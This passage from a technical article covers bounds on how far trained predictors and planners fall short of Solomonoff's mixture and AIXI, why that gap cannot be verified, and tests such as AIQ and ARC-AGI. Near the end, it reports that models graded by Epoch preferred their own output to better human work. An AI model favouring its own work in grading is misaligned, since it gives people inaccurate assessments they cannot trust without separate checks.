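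Approximation error affects how developers should collect training data. Suppose a family of tasks makes up 10% of the training episodes, and people follow the agent's intended policy in 5% of episodes. The approximation error for that family can then count up to 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 times as much. Doubling either share halves this factor. But if nobody has tried some of the intended actions, adding more tasks doesn't help, because the new episodes still don't show what those actions do.

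### How much reward planning can lose

An agent doesn't need accurate forecasts everywhere. It needs forecasts good enough to choose well, so Suwandi also gives a limit on lost reward. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. For any policy and any c of at least 1, let δ(c) be the probability that the policy ever enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training policy did. The predictor's estimate of the policy's expected reward is then wrong by at most

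δ(c) + √(½ ln 2 × c × η).

Until the agent enters a poorly covered situation, its mistakes count at most c times as much as in training. After that, the limit allows for the estimate being completely wrong. A larger c makes δ smaller but the square root bigger, so we can choose the c that gives the lowest total. Unlike a limit based on κ, this one can be useful even if the agent sometimes does things that never occurred in the data.

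To bound the loss from planning, we need to apply the limit to two policies, because the agent might overestimate the policy it chose and underestimate the best one. Suppose that η = 0.001 and that, with c = 10, each policy has a 2% chance of entering a poorly covered situation. Each estimate is then wrong by at most 0.02 + 0.059, or about 0.08, so a perfect planner loses at most 0.16. An imperfect planner can also lose the amount by which its plan falls short of the best plan for its own model.

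Suwandi illustrates the danger of poor coverage with a choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Exploring gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the model predicts a probability of 0.1. The training data contain only the safe action, which the model predicts perfectly, so η is zero. The agent therefore chooses the safe action every time and loses 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in expected reward. More experience with the safe action would never correct the mistake, because the model's predictions for that action are already right. The problem is that the better policy has an infinite κ, although the agent's own policy has a κ of 1.

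The square root in the limit is also unavoidable. Suppose the safe action again pays 1 half the time, and a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.45, but the model's estimate is 0.55. The agent chooses the risky action and loses 0.05. If the earlier policy took that action 1% of the time, η is about 0.0003. Moving the two probabilities to 0.475 and 0.525 halves the loss but reduces η to about a quarter of its value. Making the possible loss ten times smaller therefore requires an η about a hundred times smaller.

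A small approximation error matters less when one policy is clearly best. If an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, κ is at most 10 for each of them, and the best policy beats every other by at least 0.1, then the agent will always choose the best policy when η is below 0.0007.

All these limits apply to average reward over the mixture, and an agent can keep that average while failing at a particular task. Suppose two tasks are equally likely. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The rewards are reversed in the other. The ideal agent is indifferent between the buttons, so assume it presses left. An arbitrarily small error in the model can make the learned agent press right. It then loses the full reward in the first task and gains it in the second, so its average is unchanged.

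### Why planning can make errors worse

In the safe-action example, the agent avoided the action that its model got wrong. Planning can also lead an agent to choose the actions that its model gets wrong. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each 0 or 1, and then receives its reward. Every sequence of choices gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except the sequence of 20 zeros, for which the probability is one quarter. The model predicts three quarters for that sequence and is right about all the others.

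If the training data come from random choices, this sequence occurs about once in a million episodes, and η is 0.0000008 bits. But a planner compares all the sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which is the only one the model gets wrong, so the agent loses 0.25 every time. With 40 choices instead of 20, η would be another million times smaller, but the agent would lose just as much.

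The example also shows that a plan can be simple and still be rare in the training data. A sequence of twenty zeros has a very short description, so a universal prior over action sequences would give it a large weight, but random behaviour almost never produces it. Using training data that favour simple environments therefore does not ensure that the data include simple plans.

Something similar happens in trained world models, networks that predict the results of actions. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that repeatedly sample sequences of actions and concentrate on those with the best predicted results. On a simulated task of moving through a door between two rooms, one planner reached the goal 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30, even though the predicted results kept improving. The model's loss on held-out data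 was normal, but some of the positions in its training data were wrong, so it underestimated how far actions would move the agent. Long searches found plans that seemed to work only because of that error. With corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%, so a longer search is not always harmful. The experiments show that a planner can exploit a model's errors in practice, and that an ordinary measure of predictive accuracy may not reveal this. They didn't measure η or κ, and they don't test Suwandi's theorems.

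### What the theorems assume

The limits from Li and Teng and from Suwandi apply to any predictor with a given η, whatever its architecture. They are worst-case results, so they show how much harm an error of that size could do, not how much it does in a particular network. A real network may spread its errors more evenly than the constructed predictors do. Whether anyone can measure η for a real network is a separate question.

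Requiring the predictor to be computable does not remove the penalty, because for each target environment and length, a finite table can store a close copy of the ideal forecasts along with the bad ones. Such a table could be enormous. Suwandi leaves open whether limits on running time, size or training method would rule out the worst cases.

Both analyses use normalised mixtures, whereas Solomonoff's original M and the mixture in AIXI's equation include programs that stop printing. Extending the results to AIXI requires deciding what reward the agent should expect after the environment's program stops, and different answers can lead the agent to act differently. Suwandi also compares the learned agent with the best policy for the mixture, but that policy may do badly in the real environment because of an unlucky prior.

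The results for agents also assume that whoever chose the actions in the training data knew nothing relevant about the task beyond the recorded history. The doctors in the earlier example violate this assumption, and we could not detect the problem from κ.

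## How could anyone check that a system approximates the definition?

The limits in the previous section all start from η, a network's extra log loss compared with the ideal mixture. Li and Teng's formula gives η as the network's measured loss minus the ideal mixture's loss, which no program can compute if the mixture is universal.

Comparing networks with one another doesn't show whether any of them approximates the ideal, because a whole family of networks can miss the same patterns. Suwandi points out that a network can be close to the best member of its own family, or do well on unrelated text, without having a small η. Extrapolating a training curve has a similar weakness. The floor that Cowsik and colleagues fitted to their results is an estimate of how well learners of that kind would do with unlimited computing power, and the ideal might do much better.

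### Tests that can only count against a system

Suppose a predictor loses 5,000 bits on a string of 10,000 bits, and then someone finds a 1,200-bit program that prints the string. That program alone contributes 2^(−1200) to M, so the ideal loses at most 1,200 bits, and the predictor falls short by at least 3,800. In general, for any program of ℓ bits that prints x,

loss of the predictor on x − loss of the ideal on x ≥ loss of the predictor on x − ℓ.

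Further searching can only make the predictor look worse, because each new program that prints x raises M(x) and lowers the ideal's loss.

But failing to find a program shorter than 5,000 bits does not show that the predictor is close to the ideal. A shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of or that takes too long to run. The secure generator described earlier shows how large a hidden gap can be. A practical predictor loses about a million bits on the generator's output, and a tester without the key has no realistic chance of finding a program that does better. But whoever chose the key can write down a 1,000-bit program and prove that the predictor is about 999,000 bits worse than the ideal.

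The same asymmetry holds for averages. A tester can draw random programs and use each program's length as an upper limit on the ideal's loss on that program's output. If the programs average 28 bits and the predictor loses an average of 40 bits per sequence, η is at least 12. If the predictor loses only 20 bits, the lower bound is −8, which is uninformative because η is never negative. The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs passed a test of this kind, while Cowsik and colleagues' fixed-prior learner would fail one on simple arithmetic sequences.

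Every computable predictor fails at least one such test. For each predictor, Legg constructs a sequence on which it loses at least one bit per symbol. The ideal's total loss on that sequence is at most about the length of the predictor's code. If the code has a million bits, then after two million symbols the predictor has lost at least about a million bits more than the ideal. So we know in advance that no real system equals the ideal, but we still have to find out how far a given system falls short and on which data.

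### What nobody can prove

Testing can't show that a predictor is close to the ideal on a string x, and a mathematical proof would need a lower limit on the ideal's loss. Proving that the ideal loses more than n bits on x would also prove that no program of n bits or fewer prints x.

Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent formal system has a level of complexity beyond which it can't prove that any particular string is that complex, although nearly all long strings are. As with Legg's limit on proofs about predictors, the reason is that a short program could otherwise search for such a proof and then print the supposedly complex string.

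Legg's own limit also applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the rewards.

Experiments can't fill this gap either, because Legg's standard requires only that a predictor eventually stop making mistakes. No finite record can confirm or refute that, since a predictor may be right from now on after a thousand straight mistakes, or wrong next after a billion correct predictions. Log loss is more useful for testing because a predictor can at least fail to meet that standard.

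Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a general-purpose checker. No program can decide, for every piece of code, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Some programs are within 0.01 bits of M, on average over strings of 1,000 bits, and others aren't, so no checker can recognise this property in every case. A frozen neural network always finishes its calculation, so we could in principle list all its forecasts for strings of limited length. The main obstacle for these networks is that we would have no list of M's forecasts to compare them with.

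### Worlds small enough to solve

Checking is much easier when the tester knows where the data come from. Over strings of a given length, M's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average of M(x)/μ(x) for data from a known source μ is also at most 1. The probability that the ideal loses more than k bits fewer than the true source is therefore at most 1 in 2^k. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the true source loses 1,000 bits, so the ideal has a better than 99.9% chance of losing at least 990. In that case, a predictor that loses 1,000 bits loses at most 10 more than the ideal.

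This demonstrates closeness, but a predictor that always gives each side a probability of one half would pass too. A harder test needs many possible sources, so that the predictor must infer which one produced the data, and an exact mixture for comparison. Context Tree Weighting provides that mixture for the Markov sources on which Grau-Moya and colleagues' largest transformer matched the ideal.

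Finite transducers provide another. A finite transducer is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In the simplest kind, the machine takes one coin toss at each step, prints a bit and moves to its next state. For example, a machine with two states might work as follows:

- In state A, heads makes it print 0 and stay in A, and tails makes it print 1 and move to B.
- In state B, it prints 0 and returns to A, whatever the coin shows.

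This machine never prints two 1s in a row. Starting from A, it prints 010 with probability ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼, twice the probability under a fair coin. A computer can find the probability of a longer string by tracking how likely the machine is to be in each state. The computer can do this for every machine and average the results. The halting problem doesn't arise because every step prints something.

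There are (2s)^(2s) such machines with s states. This gives 256 for two states, about 47,000 for three and 10 billion for five. For ten states there are about 10^26, too many to run one by one.

A tester could even use a universal language, with strict limits on program length and running time. The seven-instruction language of Grau-Moya and colleagues has about 40 million programs of nine instructions. At a billion steps a second, a computer could run each of them for 1,000 steps in under a minute in total and calculate their mixture exactly. For programs of 20 instructions, the same job would take about 2,500 years. The C-test, an early test of sequence prediction, ran into this problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the test meant running over two trillion programs.

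Success in these worlds is good evidence that training can produce Bayesian prediction. That evidence doesn't extend to the universal mixture, because testers choose worlds in which the ideal predictions are easy to compute, and a network may succeed for the same reason. Context Tree Weighting averages over an enormous number of sources with little computation, so a network may be able to learn a similar shortcut, but no such shortcut exists for averaging over all programs.

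The small mixture also differs from the universal one on some simple data. One example is the sequence of one 0 and one 1, then two 0s and two 1s, then three of each, and so on. A short program can print it, but no finite transducer can count arbitrarily high. A network that matched the transducer mixture perfectly would keep making mistakes at the ends of long blocks, while a Solomonoff predictor would eventually stop making them.

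### A test that adapts to the agent

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that someone would still have to construct a workable test of their score. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) outlined a plan to run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argued that this would be difficult because the score involves infinitely many environments, endless interaction with each one, and a measure of complexity that nobody can compute. They also roughly estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, and many of those give the same reward whatever the agent does.

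They therefore redefined an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time, so a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30. This is computable if the number of interactions is limited. They also restricted rewards to between −1 and 1 and required that an agent acting at random average zero. They also required that the agent always be able to change its future rewards, which excludes environments where it can get stuck with high or low rewards whatever it does.

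Their "anytime" test can stop at any moment and return a score. It works like this:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about the current complexity, and let the agent act in it until the time runs out.
3. Record the agent's average reward, r.
4. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2, so that a perfect result raises it by half and the worst possible result halves it.
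5. Raise the time limit by half and return to step 2.

The score is the average of all the recorded rewards. An agent can't raise its score by failing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because the failures count too.

The tiny initial time limit suits agents of unknown speed, but it gives speed a large influence on the score. In a 20-minute test, the agent would face about 50 environments, and the first 35 would last less than a second each. A person would have no time to act in those and would average about zero, so even perfect rewards in all the others would give a score of only about 0.3. Starting at one second would help, but only if the tester already knew something about the agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define a version that ignores time, and suggest using both versions to distinguish slow agents from poor ones.

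The first trials used a simplified version without the adaptive steps. The agent moves among a few connected cells, along with two objects called Good and Evil that follow a repeating pattern. Sharing a cell with Good brings a positive reward, and sharing one with Evil brings a negative reward. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, ran Q-learning in 300 such worlds for 10,000 steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It slowly overtook a simple program that followed Good, but earned lower rewards in worlds with more complex patterns. It also did worse when other agents shared the world, because their positions multiplied the number of situations in its table.

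In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues then gave the test to 20 people from a university department. Each person made 350 moves across seven worlds, and Q-learning played the same worlds. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had tuned Q-learning's settings on similar worlds, and they couldn't erase what people remembered from one world to the next. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough.

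### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness kept closer to the original score. They drew programs at random, bit by bit, as in Solomonoff's prior, so a plain average over the sample already gives short programs more weight:

AIQ = (1/N) × (reward in program 1 + … + reward in program N).

AIQ stands for Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The programs use a tiny language with eight basic instructions, plus one that Legg and Veness added to produce a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and prints a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with all its rewards reversed, so that acting at random scores zero.

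They tested six kinds of agent. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the scores were in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes, then three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning. MC-AIXI, the agent described earlier that plans with a mixture of trees, scored highest. In shorter runs it lost its advantage, apparently because its model takes a long time to learn. More search steadily raised MC-AIXI's score, but more than eight symbols of context brought no clear gain.

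Most of the scores came from 10,000 sampled programs each, but MC-AIXI was slower and was tested on fewer. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If an agent's rewards had a standard deviation of 50 points across programs, 10,000 samples would give a 95% margin of error of about one point, and 1,000 samples about three. Legg and Veness reduced the error further by sampling more heavily from the kinds of program on which results varied most, then reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

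For programs that finish within the time limit, an agent's true average is unlikely to be far above or far below the measured one, whereas the log loss test works in only one direction. But about 10% of the sampled programs exceeded the limit. If an agent averages 40 on the other 90%, its average over all the programs could in principle be anywhere from 26 to 46. Raising the time limit made no measurable difference, which suggests that slow programs matter little in practice, though programs that never finish would exceed any limit.

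AIQ also can't show how close an agent is to the maximum. The best possible score is at least as high as MC-AIXI's, but it could be much higher. Since AIQ is an average, an agent can score well and still fail completely in a rare environment. An environment with a probability of 2^(−20) has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples.

Legg and Veness expected a simple, natural machine to give sensible results, even though contrived ones don't. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols or reversed the order of reward and observation. As they acknowledge, these are all small changes to a single language, so the result only slightly weakens the objection that the ranking depends on the machine.

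Both groups of researchers judged their tests by intuition. Legg and Veness took the expected ranking as a sign that AIQ worked, while Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took an unexpected tie as a sign that their test didn't. Legg and Veness concede that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. If a future test ranked one very capable system above another, nobody would have a reliable intuition to check the ranking against.

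### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed measuring something different. A system can gain almost any skill if its designers build the skill in or supply enough practice, so Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task and one course of training, the central part of the formula is roughly

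difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems reach the same level at a game whose difficulty is 0.8. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.7. The first has an efficiency of 4 and the second 1. The full definition averages over courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet's definition separates learning from existing competence, as Drexler wanted. The Legg–Hutter score also rewards fast learning, because a slow learner loses reward along the way, but it doesn't penalise an agent for knowledge that its designers built in. Chollet's definition does, although someone has to choose the range of tasks. It uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure difficulty, prior knowledge and experience, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

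Chollet's practical test, now called ARC-AGI, controls these quantities instead of calculating them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

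When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced this version in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

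Such rapid progress on a test designed to resist memorisation makes it hard to argue that current systems can't learn unfamiliar rules by acting. But the 30-point difference between the two set-ups is larger than the difference between the two models on the standard set-up. The score therefore measures a model together with its surrounding software. Anyone comparing "GPT-6.2 Astra" with an ideal agent first has to decide how much of that software is part of the agent.

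The scores also don't measure efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because they count the actions a system takes during a game but not the data and practice that went into its training. Keeping the games secret prevents a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still train on thousands of similar games. That practice can raise the system's ARC score, even though Chollet's definition counts it as experience, which lowers the system's efficiency. A score of 100% also leaves no room to measure further improvement, much as percentiles can't distinguish degrees of superhuman performance.

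### What benchmarks say about a universal score

Adding up a system's benchmark results is a poor way to estimate its Legg–Hutter score. If all the games in a benchmark together have one billionth of the total weight, going from complete failure to perfection on them adds at most a billionth to the score. The results are useful only as evidence of how the system would do on other tasks, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the testers chose the games.

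If a system succeeds on all 100 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 3% of that collection. This bound applies only to the collection sampled, and nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from all computable environments. Developers also study popular benchmarks, so later systems may be better prepared for those tasks than for others.

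In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores carry over to its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from that work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

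An index and a set of work tasks weight a system's abilities differently, so two systems can tie on one and be far apart on the other. In the same way, the ranking of agents X and Y reversed when the complexities of their environments were swapped. Epoch's tasks show that models can nearly tie on a broad index and still differ greatly in useful work, although tasks from a single organisation can't show which model is better in general. A universal score is also a single average, so it could hide such differences too.

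Hand grading is slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to let AI systems grade one another. But the models prefer their own work, and if they favour it even over better work, their grades can't replace human grades without separate checks for bias.

Genewein and colleagues describe benchmark stitching, a method that places results from different models and benchmarks on a common scale. When old tests become too easy, harder ones can extend the scale, which allows better comparisons over time. But the scale has no known top, so it can't measure what fraction of the distance to AIXI a system has covered.

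### Checking an answer and checking a system

Some answers can be checked with near certainty even though the systems that produce them can't. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a random search. People don't have to trust the proof's source, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

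A large batch of AI mathematics, which Genewein and colleagues mention as an example of what current systems can do, shows the difference. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). Readers can confirm that those formal theorems are true without knowing anything about the model.

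Judging the model also requires knowing how often it failed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate covers only the problems OpenAI chose. A thousand checked proofs would show that a system can do remarkable mathematics, but not that its forecasts are close to Solomonoff's or that it would choose good actions in an unfamiliar situation.

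A proof checker can make up for a poor predictor by discarding its invalid proofs. Forecasts can't be filtered this way, because a forecast that gives rain a probability of 70% may have been the best possible one even if the day stays dry. Actions are even harder to check, because people often learn that a plan was bad only after carrying it out.

A designer can sometimes build a limited check into the system. AIXItl, for example, runs only programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. When it acts on one of them, the proof guarantees a minimum expected reward, but it doesn't show how much higher AIXI's expected reward would be.
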